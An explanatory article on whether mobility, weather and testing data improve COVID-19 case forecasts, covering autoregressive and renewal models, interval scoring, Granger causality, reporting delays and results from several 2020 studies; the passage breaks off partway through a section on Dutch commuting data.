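# Do mobility, weather and testing data improve forecasts of epidemic case counts?

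## What is being compared, and how is a gain measured?

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths an infectious disease will cause over the coming days or weeks. Health agencies use these forecasts to plan staff, beds and public measures. The simplest models use only past values of the series they predict. For example, a *univariate* model of COVID-19 predicts future case counts from past ones. A *multivariate* model also uses other series, such as the number of trips people make, the temperature or the number of tests. Each extra series is called a *covariate* (many papers write "auxiliary indicator" or "signal").

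People infect one another when they meet, so a change in how much they move about ought to show up in the case count some days later. Whether adding a covariate such as mobility improves a forecast still has to be tested. It does if the model with the covariate comes closer to the true counts, on dates outside its training data, than the same model without it. Most of the evidence comes from COVID-19.

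### What a daily case count counts

A reported daily case count is the number of positive tests a health authority records for one day, not the number of people infected that day. Someone infected on a Monday may fall ill on Friday, take a test on Saturday and appear in the official figures the following Tuesday. People who are never tested are not counted. The date assigned to a case also differs from place to place. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, note that US states dated cases by the day of the report, mostly with a delay of a day or two, while the UK used the day the patient gave the sample.

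Laboratories and offices slow down at weekends, so case counts follow a strong weekly cycle. In the 13 US states that Nash and colleagues studied, counts were low on Sundays and Mondays and peaked on Thursdays and Fridays. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the authorities were at least twice as likely to report a test on a weekday as on a Sunday, according to *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data*. *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases allow accurate 2-week predictions* reports that European counts in 2020 were roughly 20% below the average of the surrounding week on Mondays and Tuesdays. In *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, US deaths followed the same seven-day cycle as US cases, which suggests that the cycle comes from office hours rather than biology.

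Forecasters reduce the weekly pattern in case counts by replacing each day's count with the average of that day and the six before it. Each average includes every day of the week once, so most of the pattern cancels out. But the average is centred three days in the past, so it shows turns in the epidemic late. Today's average also shares six of its seven days with tomorrow's, which makes tomorrow's very easy to predict and can make almost any model look good one day ahead. This overlap shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead and is gone at seven days.

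### The same model with and without a covariate

A standard univariate model is the *autoregressive* (AR) model, which predicts future values as a weighted sum of recent past ones. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, used a version that is small enough to write out in full:

$$Q_\tau(Y_{\ell,t+a}) = \alpha + \beta_0 Y_{\ell,t} + \beta_1 Y_{\ell,t-7} + \beta_2 Y_{\ell,t-14}$$

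With a covariate it becomes:

$$Q_\tau(Y_{\ell,t+a}) = \alpha + \beta_0 Y_{\ell,t} + \beta_1 Y_{\ell,t-7} + \beta_2 Y_{\ell,t-14} + \gamma_0 X_{\ell,t} + \gamma_1 X_{\ell,t-7} + \gamma_2 X_{\ell,t-14}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $Y_{\ell,t}$ is the seven-day average of new cases per 100,000 people in place $\ell$ on day $t$, the day of the forecast.
- $a$ is the *horizon*, the number of days ahead, here from 7 to 21.
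- $X_{\ell,t}$ is the value of the covariate in the same place on the same day.
- $Q_\tau$ is the $\tau$-quantile, the value that the outcome should stay below with probability $\tau$. For $\tau = 0.5$ this is the median, the forecast's central value.
- $\alpha$ is a constant, the $\beta$s are the weights on past cases, and the $\gamma$s are the weights on the covariate. The fitting procedure chooses all of them afresh for every horizon and every quantile.

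The univariate model uses the current case rate, the rate a week ago and the rate two weeks ago. The second model adds the covariate's values at the same three times. If every $\gamma$ is zero, the second equation reduces to the first, so any difference in accuracy comes from the $X$ terms. McDonald and colleagues fitted both models on the latest 21 days of data from 306 US hospital referral regions (groups of counties that share major hospitals). This gives 306 × 21 = 6,426 data points per fit, which is plenty for so few weights.

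Both equations use only values up to day $t$, but some covariates, such as public holidays, are known in advance. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), a report on Amazon's pretrained forecasting model, separates these "known" covariates from "past-only" ones. Temperature doesn't fit neatly into either group, because next week's value is available only as a weather forecast. A study that puts the measured temperature of the target week into its model is therefore using a number that nobody had when the forecast would have been made.

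### Three things that papers call "multivariate"

The word covers at least three different designs, and a gain in one of them is no evidence for the others.

In some papers, "multivariate" refers to outside covariates, as in the second equation above. In others, it refers to case counts of the same disease in several regions, forecast together so that a rise in one region can inform the forecast for its neighbour. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the second sense. Its 40 "multivariate" epidemic datasets each contain between 4 and 107 regional case series, and none includes mobility, weather or testing data. Pooling regions can improve forecasts. Ansari and colleagues forecast respiratory infections in 31 European countries from 67 successive starting dates, first one country at a time and then jointly. The joint forecasts were more accurate at horizons beyond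 one week.

In other papers the extra series are further measures of the disease itself. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flusion*, forecast US hospital admissions for influenza, a series that covered only one normal season. They added two older series, one based on doctor visits and one on admissions at selected hospitals. On an error score where lower is better, their main model averaged 30.3 when they trained it on all three measures and all places together, 41.5 with the admissions series alone, and 37.8 when they trained it separately for each place. The older series served as extra training history, from which the model could learn what a flu season looks like. The model did not use this week's doctor visits to predict next week's admissions, so the result does not show whether current data from another series improve a forecast.

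The designs can overlap. If a model uses the latest share of doctor visits with COVID symptoms alongside past cases, that share is the $X$ in the equation and counts as a covariate. The five indicators that McDonald and colleagues tested were covariates of this kind and brought modest gains. Mobility, weather and testing data are outside covariates in the ordinary sense, and the question of whether extra data help is mainly about them.

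### Scoring a forecast

The simplest error measure is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Its average over many places and dates is the *mean absolute error* (MAE). If a model forecasts 100 cases on three occasions and the outcomes are 105, 120 and 160, the errors are 5, 20 and 60, and the MAE is 28.3.

Most forecasts of COVID-19 came with ranges around the central value, and the MAE ignores these. The usual score for ranges is the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for use on *forecast hubs*, public platforms where many teams submit forecasts in one format on a fixed schedule. It builds on the score of a single interval. Take an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$ (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do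 with the constant in the AR model). Its score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

A wide interval costs its width. An interval that misses costs its width plus a penalty that grows with the size of the miss, and the penalty is steeper for intervals that promised more certainty. The WIS combines the median $m$ with $K$ such intervals:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

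The formula reduces to the absolute error when there are no intervals. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used eleven intervals, but one is enough to show how the formula works. In an invented example, two forecasters both give a median of 100. The cautious forecaster gives an 80% interval from 70 to 140, and the bold one gives an 80% interval from 90 to 110. For an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 points for each case by which the actual count falls outside the interval.

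| Outcome | Absolute error (both) | WIS, cautious | WIS, bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 105 | 5 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 120 | 20 | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| 160 | 60 | 38.0 | 54.7 |
| Mean | 28.3 | 18.6 | 24.1 |

In the middle row, the cautious interval contains 120, so its penalty is only its width of 70, and the WIS is (½ × 20 + 0.1 × 70) / 1.5 = 11.3. The bold interval has a width of 20 and misses by 10, so its penalty is 20 + 100 = 120, and the WIS is (½ × 20 + 0.1 × 120) / 1.5 = 14.7. The two forecasters have the same MAE but quite different WIS. A covariate can also improve a model's ranges without changing its central forecasts, so a study that reports only the MAE may miss a gain. Bracher and colleagues also stress that the WIS is a *proper* score, meaning that forecasters have no incentive to report anything other than what they believe.

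Both measures are in units of cases, so big places and peak weeks dominate the averages. A covariate that improves forecasts in the quiet months but worsens them at the peak can appear harmful overall. Nash and colleagues scored the logarithms of the counts instead, to put small and large outbreaks on one scale.

A WIS of 24 is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the task was. Forecasters therefore compare it with the score of a *flat-line baseline*, which predicts that the latest observed value will continue and bases its ranges on the size of past changes. If the model's score divided by the baseline's is below 1, the model beat the flat line. In Ray and colleagues' influenza task, the flat line scored 48.5 and a second baseline, which continued the recent trend, scored 43.9. One of the competing models scored 47.3, so it beat the first baseline but not the second. *Mind the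 Baseline* shows that the share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which of ten methods was used to build it.

### Isolating what the covariate adds

A model with covariates can beat a flat-line forecast even if the covariates add little. Suppose a flat line has an average WIS of 50, an AR model has 40, and the same AR model with mobility data has 39. The full model is 22% better than the flat line, but adding mobility data improved the AR model by only 2.5%. Past cases account for 10 of the 11 points gained.

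The comparison that matters is an *ablation*, which runs the same model with and without one input and keeps everything else the same. The two AR equations above can be compared this way because they share their lags, training days, places and scoring. A study that compares a neural network with mobility data to an AR model without them changes both the model and the data, so it can't show which made the difference. Even in an ablation, the three extra weights might improve forecasts by stabilizing the fit, whatever the covariate measures. McDonald and colleagues checked this by replacing each indicator with random draws from its own history. These random values brought essentially no improvement, so the gains they had found did depend on what the indicators measured.

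*Rolling-origin evaluation* repeats the forecast from many successive dates, using only earlier data each time. McDonald and colleagues issued a forecast for every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020 and refitted the model each day. A single test period gives much weaker evidence, because it may contain only one rise or one fall, and a covariate may help more in one than in the other. Splitting the days at random into training and test sets is worse still, because the model would learn from days after the one it predicts. With seven-day averages, a test day would also share most of its data with neighbouring days in the training set.

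### Why correlation with cases is not enough

Papers often introduce a covariate by showing that it rises and falls with the case count, perhaps with a lead of a week or two. This is weak evidence that the covariate improves forecasts, because past case counts are also correlated with future ones. A covariate can improve a forecast only if it contains information about future cases that past cases do not.

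The idea goes back to the economist Clive Granger. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed to say that one series "causes" another if including its past makes the best possible prediction of the other more accurate. For cases $Y$ and a covariate $X$ the condition is

$$\sigma^2(Y \mid \text{past } Y,\ \text{past } X) < \sigma^2(Y \mid \text{past } Y)$$

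where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction error. Granger gave an extreme example of two series that both climb in a straight line. They correlate perfectly, and either one predicts the next value of the other exactly. But each is already exactly predictable from its own past, so there is no error left for the other to remove.

The same thing can happen in a less artificial setting. In this invented example, people search the web for symptoms when the news reports case numbers, and each week's search index equals the average of this week's and last week's cases. A univariate rule forecasts next week's cases by repeating the latest change: next week = 2 × this week − last week. A second rule uses the searches in place of last week's count: next week = 3 × this week − 2 × searches.

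| Week | Cases | Searches | Forecast from cases alone | Forecast from cases and searches | Absolute error (both) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 150 | 135 | 140 | 140 | 10 |
| 4 | 190 | 170 | 180 | 180 | 10 |
| 5 | 230 | 210 | 230 | 230 | 0 |
| 6 | 250 | 240 | 270 | 270 | 20 |
| 7 | 240 | 245 | 270 | 270 | 30 |
| 8 | 210 | 225 | 230 | 230 | 20 |
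| 9 | 170 | 190 | 180 | 180 | 10 |
| 10 | 140 | 155 | 130 | 130 | 10 |

The correlation between searches and cases is 0.94, but the MAE is 13.75 with or without the searches. Better weights would not change this, since any weighted sum of this week's cases, last week's cases and the searches is also a weighted sum of the two case counts alone. Both rules overshoot from week 6 to week 9, when the wave slows and turns. To help in those weeks, a covariate would have to turn before the cases did, and the searches only follow the cases.

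With the same numbers, a weak comparison can produce a false gain. A flat-line forecast, which uses only this week's count, has an MAE of 30 over these eight weeks. Compared with that forecast, the rule with searches appears to cut the error by more than half, even though the searches contain only old case counts. The univariate model in an ablation therefore needs enough lags to use the predictive information in past cases.

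Granger's word "causes" is stronger than his test justifies. He warned that a third series which drives both of the others can produce a spurious result. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, predictive causality does not establish structural causality, which concerns what would happen if someone changed the covariate. A series that only shares a cause with infections is still useful for forecasting as long as the link holds, but a health minister who wants to know whether closing shops will lower cases needs a different kind of study.

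The choice of data for measuring the error also matters. Adding parameters nearly always improves a model's fit to its training data, so a better fit there is not evidence of a better forecast. *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* (2023) notes that tests on data outside the training set are closer to what Granger intended.

Each forecast must be tested on *vintage data*, which are the past data as they stood on the day of the forecast, with late reports still missing and errors still uncorrected. *Finalized data* are the same series after all later corrections. A covariate that looks useful in finalized data may be less useful in the vintage data that forecasters had.

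## Why might mobility, weather or testing data add information?

An infection takes a week or more to appear in the case count, so mobility data can show a change in people's movements while the count still reflects contacts from before the change. This head start is the main reason to expect mobility data to improve forecasts, and the length of the delay determines how far ahead the data can help.

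### From contact to case report

Someone who catches the virus first goes through the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time*, pooled published estimates and found a mean of 6.5 days for the original virus, 4.6 for the Delta variant and 3.6 for Omicron. A second meta-analysis, *Consolidating Estimates of the Incubation Period for Omicron Subvariants From the Literature*, estimates 3.7 days for Omicron.

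Belgians with symptoms took a test 2.3 days after falling ill on average and had their positive result after 2.9 days, according to *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium*. The result then has to reach the official count. In New York City in August and September 2020, this took 3.3 days from the day of the test, according to *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*. Only 4% of cases entered the count on the day of the test, and 87% did so within five days.

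The incubation period, the Belgian delay to the test and the New York delay add up to about 12 days from infection to report for the original virus and 9 for Omicron. This sum is rough because it mixes places and periods, but estimates of the total delay are similar. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) uses about five days from exposure to symptoms and five more to the report. For a later wave in Taiwan, *Assessment of the fatality rate and transmissibility taking account of undetected cases* gives a mean of 8 days with a standard deviation of 5.3, so the delay varies a lot from person to person. Ten days is a reasonable round figure for COVID-19.

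### The renewal and reporting equations

Two equations turn this chain into a model. The *renewal equation* describes how infections produce new infections:

$$I_t = R_t \sum_{k\ge 1} g_k\, I_{t-k}$$

The *reporting equation* describes how infections become cases:

$$C_t = \omega_t\,\rho_t \sum_{k\ge 1} \pi_k\, I_{t-k}$$

The symbols, partly renamed from Goldwasser and colleagues' version, have these meanings:

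- $I_t$ is the number of people who catch the virus on day $t$. Nobody observes this number directly.
- $R_t$ is the *reproduction number*, the average number of people whom one infected person infects under the conditions of day $t$. Infections grow if it stays above 1 and shrink if it stays below.
- $g_k$ is the share of transmission that happens $k$ days after the infecting person caught the virus.
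- $C_t$ is the expected number of cases in the report for day $t$.
- $\rho_t$ is the detected share, the fraction of infections that ever enter the count.
- $\pi_k$ is the probability that a detected infection enters the count $k$ days after it happened.
- $\omega_t$ is a factor for the day of the week, for example 0.8 on a Monday with 20% fewer reports than usual.

Suppose the sum in the renewal equation is 1,000 and $R_t$ is 1.2. Then 1,200 people catch the virus today. Goldwasser and colleagues cite an estimated detected share of 13% for COVID-19 up to September 2020. At that rate, 156 of the 1,200 will appear in the case count over the following weeks.

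Some models omit the second equation and put reported cases directly into the first, which *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) describes as the simple case. This introduces a time shift. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) explain in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* that if the delay from infection to observation is $d$ days, today's data provide information about the reproduction number $d$ days ago. A model that uses only case data therefore has to extrapolate how transmission has changed since then.

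### Where each covariate enters

Mobility and weather affect the reproduction number, $R_t$. For a simple epidemic model, Gostic and colleagues write $R_t$ as the product of the transmission rate, the share of people still susceptible and the average time an infected person is infectious. Mobility affects the transmission rate by changing how often people meet, and weather affects it by, for instance, moving people indoors. But a new variant can raise the transmission rate while mobility stays the same, and growing immunity lowers the susceptible share. The same amount of travel may therefore go with an $R_t$ of 1.2 in one season and 0.8 in another, so a weight for mobility estimated in spring may be wrong by winter.

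Schwabe, Persson and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Predicting COVID-19 Spread from Large-Scale Mobility Data*, built the dependence on mobility and weather into a model for Switzerland. In simplified form, their reproduction number is

$$R_t = \exp(\beta_0 + \theta_1 m_t + \theta_2 w_t)$$

where $m_t$ stands for several counts of trips within a canton, derived from mobile phone signals, and $w_t$ is the day's maximum temperature. Trips between cantons enter elsewhere. They bring in infections from outside, so the model adds an estimate of infected travellers to the local cases.

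In this formula, the covariates multiply past infections. A drop in mobility that lowers $R_t$ by a quarter prevents 25 infections on a day that would have had 100, and 2,500 on a day that would have had 10,000. The AR equation of McDonald and colleagues instead adds a covariate term to past cases. As written, a given change in the covariate shifts the forecast by the same number of cases whether the epidemic is small or large. Taking the logarithm of case counts removes this mismatch because it turns multiplication into addition.

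Testing affects $\rho_t$, the share of infections that are detected. If health authorities find a constant share, such as 13% every week, cases grow and shrink at the same rate as infections. But if the share rises from 10% to 15% while infections stay level, reported cases rise by half. A model that uses only case counts can't distinguish this rise from faster spread, and may forecast further growth. Test counts could help distinguish the two, although they are an imperfect measure of the detected share because people also take more tests when more of them are ill.

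A new test site can raise the case count within days, whereas a change in contacts affects it only after the full delay from infection to reporting. Testing data could therefore be useful even for forecasts a few days ahead, for which mobility data would add little.

### What the delay implies for the horizon

The cases in the report $a$ days from now come partly from infections up to today and partly from later ones. The sum in the reporting equation splits accordingly:

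$$C_{t+a} = \omega_{t+a}\,\rho_{t+a}\left(\sum_{k\ge a} \pi_k\, I_{t+a-k} + \sum_{k<a} \pi_k\, I_{t+a-k}\right)$$

The first sum contains the infections up to today, and the second contains those still to come. *Intensive care unit occupancy predictions in the COVID-19 pandemic* splits its forecasts of hospital admissions in the same way. The size of the first sum depends on the delays. With the Taiwanese distribution and a steady number of infections, about three quarters of the cases reported next week come from people who have already caught the virus. The share falls to about a quarter in the second week and about 1% in the fourth.

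The case count shows only part of these past infections, so mobility data can add information. If the delay from infection to report is fixed at ten days, today's report shows the infections of ten days ago, and a forecast for $a$ days ahead has to account for $a$ days of transmission that no report has shown yet. Mobility data up to today cover the first ten of those days, or fewer if the data come out late.

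| Days ahead | Days of transmission to bridge | Covered by mobility data up to today | Still in the future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 14 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 28 | 28 | 10 | 18 |

One day ahead, a forecast based on the recent trend in cases is unlikely to be far off, so mobility data can improve it only a little. At 7 to 14 days, an undetected change in $R_t$ has had time to affect case counts, and mobility data already cover most or all of the period when the relevant contacts occur. At 28 days, most of those contacts have yet to happen, so mobility data do not yet cover them.

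Real forecasts fit this pattern. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) reports on forecasts collected from 13 teams in the autumn of 2020. The researchers removed case forecasts more than two weeks ahead from the default view of their website because they came to think these depended too much on restrictions that governments had not yet announced. Almost no model clearly beat a forecast of no change for cases beyond one or two weeks. For deaths, which follow infection after a longer delay, several models did so at three or even four weeks. The longer delay is a plausible reason, but German deaths also rose quite steadily during the study, which made a forecast of no change easy to beat.

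### A worked example

In this invented example, everyone who passes on the virus does so exactly five days after catching it. That is close to the 4.8 days Xu and colleagues found between the start of symptoms in one patient and in the person they infected, for the original virus. Detected infections are counted exactly ten days after they happen, and the share detected is constant. The reproduction number has been 1.2 for months. Today, on day 0, a fall in contacts lowers it to 0.9. Today's report shows 1,000 cases.

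The first forecast comes from an AR model that uses only past cases. Those cases grew by 20% every five days, so the forecast for $a$ days ahead is $1{,}000 \times 1.2^{a/5}$. The second forecast adds mobility data to the same model and assumes that contacts stay at today's level. The effect of the drop in mobility is estimated correctly from earlier drops. It lowers the growth factor of new infections per five-day generation by a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.9 (0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75).

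Infections on days 0 to 4 are therefore 25% below the old path. Infections on days 5 to 9 are 0.75² = 0.56 times the old path, and each later five-day generation adds another factor of 0.75. Cases reported on day 28 were infected on day 18, in the fourth generation after the fall, so their number is 0.75⁴ = 0.32 times the old path.

| Days ahead | Day of infection | Forecast without mobility | Forecast with mobility | Outcome if contacts stay low | Outcome if contacts recover on day 10 |
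| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | −3 | 1,291 | 1,291 | 1,291 | 1,291 |
| 14 | 4 | 1,666 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 28 | 18 | 2,776 | 878 | 878 | 1,561 |

At seven days the mobility data make no difference to the forecast, because everyone counted by then caught the virus before contacts fell. At 14 days the forecast without mobility data is a third too high, and at 28 days it is more than three times too high if contacts stay low. If people instead return to their old habits on day 10, the forecast with mobility data is 44% too low at 28 days, though still more accurate than the one without.

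The forecast error from misestimating the effect also grows with the horizon. If the model had learned that such a fall lowers the reproduction number to 1.0 instead of the true 0.9, its forecast would be 11% too high at 14 days and 52% too high at 28, even if contacts stayed low.

The gain also depends on the forecast date. Suppose the fall in contacts happened a week ago and today's report again shows 1,000 cases. The reports do not yet reflect the fall, but now even the seven-day forecasts differ, at 1,291 cases without mobility data and 968, the correct number, with them. A few days later, the case counts begin to reflect the fall, and the univariate model starts to adjust. In months when contacts are steady, the two forecasts agree at every horizon. A covariate may therefore be very useful for a few weeks but barely change a model's average score over a year.

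In real epidemics, delays and generation times vary, so the first signs of a fall show up in the reports before day 10, and the full effect takes longer to appear.

### Inputs with a known and an unknown future

Forecasters know the day of the week and the public holidays for every future date. A day-of-the-week factor like $\omega_t$ can therefore improve forecasts of daily counts at any horizon, though it matters much less for weekly totals. The renewal model in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) includes such a factor.

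Some of the weather that affects future case counts is already known. If weather affects case counts ten days later, a 14-day forecast depends on the weather over the past ten days, which is on record, and over the next four days, which meteorologists predict fairly well. A 28-day forecast depends on 18 days of future weather, and for the later days a seasonal average may be the best available guess.

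Mobility has no forecasting service like the one for weather. McDonald and colleagues' AR model does not need mobility forecasts because it uses only past values, with separate weights for each forecast horizon. Those weights reflect how long changes in the covariate have lasted on average. Bosse and colleagues used no mobility data and kept the reproduction number constant after the forecast date, which roughly continues the latest trend.

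Models that take future contacts as an input must assume or predict them. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) forecasts French hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead from 13 starting dates in autumn 2020. One version of the model took contacts from mobility data and held them at the last observed level. In another, a language model estimated how people would change their contacts each week, given the state of the epidemic and the rules in force. The second version had a mean weighted interval score (WIS) of 1,298, against 2,443 for the first, where lower is better. Some of this gain may come from differences in how the two versions distributed contacts across age groups, rather than from anticipating behaviour. The language models also date from years after 2020, so they may have learned from their training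 data how people in France behaved that autumn. Even so, their largest errors came just before the second lockdown, because the forecasts assumed that the existing rules would continue.

Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a covariate's future values must themselves be forecast. They used COVID-19 cases to forecast admissions at English hospitals. One of their models used cases from seven days earlier, so it could rely on recorded case counts for forecasts up to a week ahead but needed a separate case forecast beyond that. Another model spread the effect of cases over a range of delays. Its weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) at 14 days was 1.09 times that of a forecast of no change. When the researchers reran it with the case counts that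 later occurred, the ratio fell to 0.67. The model was the same in both runs, so the whole difference came from errors in the case forecasts.

Retrospective studies can overstate how much a covariate improves forecasts if they use values that were not yet available on the forecast date. *Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management* (Ilin, Annan-Phan and colleagues, 2021) forecasts cases up to ten days ahead from 21 days of mobility data, but uses the mobility later observed for days after the forecast date. This should matter little at horizons of a few days, because most of the relevant contacts have already happened. The overstatement grows as the horizon approaches the reporting delay and extends beyond it.

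## Does mobility data improve case forecasts?

Mobility data greatly improved forecasts of the first wave in spring 2020. Tests on later months mostly found that it improved forecasts slightly, made no difference, or made them somewhat less accurate. The epidemic had changed by then, but the early gains also look large because researchers measured them against weak univariate models.

### What the datasets measure

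Mobility datasets all count movements that a phone or an app can register, not meetings between people. Most published figures give the change from a period before the pandemic.

| Dataset | What it counts | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Visits to shops, groceries, parks, stations and workplaces, and time spent at home | The same weekday in January and early February 2020 |
| Apple | Requests for driving, walking or transit directions in Apple Maps | 13 January 2020 |
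| SafeGraph | Visits to places such as restaurants and schools, trips within and between US counties, distance from home | Depends on the study |
| Facebook | Trips within and between small map squares | Depends on the study |
| Swisscom (telecom) | Trips between postcode areas, by purpose and means of transport | The two weeks before the first Swiss case |

The telecom data are the most detailed. Schwabe and colleagues report that Swisscom, the largest Swiss provider, located each SIM card about every five minutes from the signals it exchanged with antennas, with a median error of 132 metres. A trip counted when the card moved to another postcode area and stayed there for at least 20 minutes. Visiting a neighbour in the same area did not count, although it could spread the virus. Apple's data have a similar weakness, because a request for driving directions looks the same whether the driver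 is going to a party or an empty beach. Mao and colleagues point out that movement does not determine how many people someone meets or how old those people are.

The datasets also cover some groups better than others. Google and Apple data include only people who use their software, while telecom data include every mobile device without requiring users to opt in. People without a phone, such as most young children, are missing from all of them. Ilin and colleagues warn that phone users may be less typical of the population in poorer countries, but they cite earlier work in which uneven phone ownership did not greatly distort estimates of overall mobility.

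Mobility data coverage also varies by place. *The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level* (Hssayeni, Chala and colleagues, 2021) notes that Apple published no figures for counties with too few trips per day. *Systematic analysis of the effectiveness of adding human mobility data* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) had case counts for 3,135 US counties. For the same period, it found complete SafeGraph trip data for 3,116 of them, Apple driving data for 2,064 and Google workplace data for 990. A result based on Google data may therefore provide little evidence about small rural counties.

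### Large gains in spring 2020

Ilin and colleagues modelled the daily growth rate of confirmed cases. In outline, their model is

$$\log C_t - \log C_{t-1} = \alpha + \delta_{\text{weekday}} + \sum_{k=1}^{21} \gamma_k\, m_{t-k}$$

where $C_t$ is the cumulative number of confirmed cases in a place, $\alpha$ is that place's usual growth rate, $\delta$ adjusts for the day of the week, and $m_{t-k}$ is mobility $k$ days earlier. The comparison model leaves out the mobility terms.

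For Los Angeles, they forecast the ten days up to 15 April 2020. The model without mobility gave 30,716 cases by the end of that period, and the model with mobility gave 12,650. The true number was 10,496, so the first forecast was almost three times too high and the second 21% too high. The pattern was similar in most other places. This table gives the median percentage error in each group of regions:

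| Regions | 7 days, with mobility | 7 days, without | 10 days, with mobility | 10 days, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries worldwide | 9.5 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 31.1 |
| US counties | 11.0 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 79.5 |
| Italian provinces | −2.1 | 74.0 | 13.3 | 168.0 |
| Chinese prefectures | 6.1 | 28.1 | 131.1 | 128.8 |

These errors are signed, so forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low. A median near zero, as in Italy at seven days, means that the forecasts were not systematically too high or too low, though individual forecasts could still be inaccurate. Nearly all the errors without mobility data are large and positive, so adding the data mainly stopped the model from predicting too many cases.

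A better univariate model might have avoided much of this. Without the mobility terms, the equation above contains only a fixed growth rate for each place and weekday, so it continues the average growth of the training period, which works poorly in the middle of a lockdown. By 6 April, California's stay-at-home order was more than two weeks old, long enough for the slowdown to appear in the case counts. An AR model that used the latest growth rates would have captured part of it. The forecasts also used mobility data from the forecast period, which would not have been known in advance, though this matters less at such short horizons. Mobility data probably did improve forecasts in spring 2020, but by less than the Los Angeles numbers suggest.

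Schwabe and colleagues studied the same wave in Switzerland, from 24 February to 26 April 2020, with data on about 1.5 billion trips. Their model is a *Hawkes process*, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Here the events are cases:

$$\lambda_i(t) = R_i(t) \sum_{s<t} \phi(t-s)\,\bigl(y_{i,s} + \alpha\, n_{i,s}\bigr)$$

The expected number of cases in canton $i$ on day $t$, $\lambda_i(t)$, depends on the earlier reported cases $y_{i,s}$ and on $n_{i,s}$, the estimated number of infected people who travelled into the canton on day $s$. The function $\phi$ spreads the effect of each case over the following days, and $\alpha$ weights each infected traveller relative to a local case. Trips within the canton and the day's temperature determine the reproduction number $R_i(t)$, as described in the previous section.

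To estimate $n$, the model multiplies the number of trips from every other canton by the share of that canton's population with a reported case. If people make 10,000 trips from a canton where one in 1,000 inhabitants has a reported case, the model estimates ten infected arrivals.

Across horizons of 5 to 21 days, the Hawkes model had a root mean squared error (RMSE, an error measure that gives extra weight to large misses) of 13.34 daily cases per canton, compared with 15.41 for the best competing model, a neural network. Because the competing models used the same mobility data, this difference shows that the Hawkes model was better suited to the task, but not how much the mobility data contributed.

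The ablations come closer to answering that question. Removing the correction for travel between cantons raised the RMSE from 13.34 to 13.69, or 2.6%. Replacing the telecom data with Google data raised it from 13.34 to 14.75, or 10.6%. But Google's data contain no trips between regions, so that version also lacked the travel correction. Its RMSE was 7.7% higher than that of the telecom version without the correction. Schwabe and colleagues did not test a version without any mobility data, so the total gain from mobility data remains unknown.

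Their test is also easier than a real forecast. They trained the model on all cantons but one and tested it on the canton left out, over the same weeks, so the model could learn how the national wave rose and fell before predicting it there. The link between mobility and cases can also differ within one country and one wave. In Geneva, cases peaked much later after the drop in mobility than in other cantons, and the model's forecasts were too low.

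### Smaller gains from summer 2020

*The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Schoot Uiterkamp, Gösgens and colleagues, 2022) tested whether commuting data help to forecast cases in the 355 municipalities of the Netherlands. The model classes each municipality's inhabitants as susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. It has one infection rate for local contacts and another for contacts through commuting. Setting the commuting rate to zero gives the same model without mobility.

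The commuting numbers came from pre-pandemic statistics on where people live and work, adjusted with Google's data on workplace visits. The researchers re-estimated both infection rates for each day, so if every commuting number doubled, the estimated infection rate for commuting would halve and the fit would stay the same. The study therefore mainly tests whether knowing which municipalities exchange commuters helps. It provides little evidence on whether a national rise or fall in travel predicts cases.

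The model with commuting fitted the data clearly better than the one without it until the partial lockdown of 14 October 2020. Up to then, the difference between the two models on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, was usually above 10, which statisticians treat as strong evidence. For the rest of the year, the difference mostly lay between −2.5 and 10.

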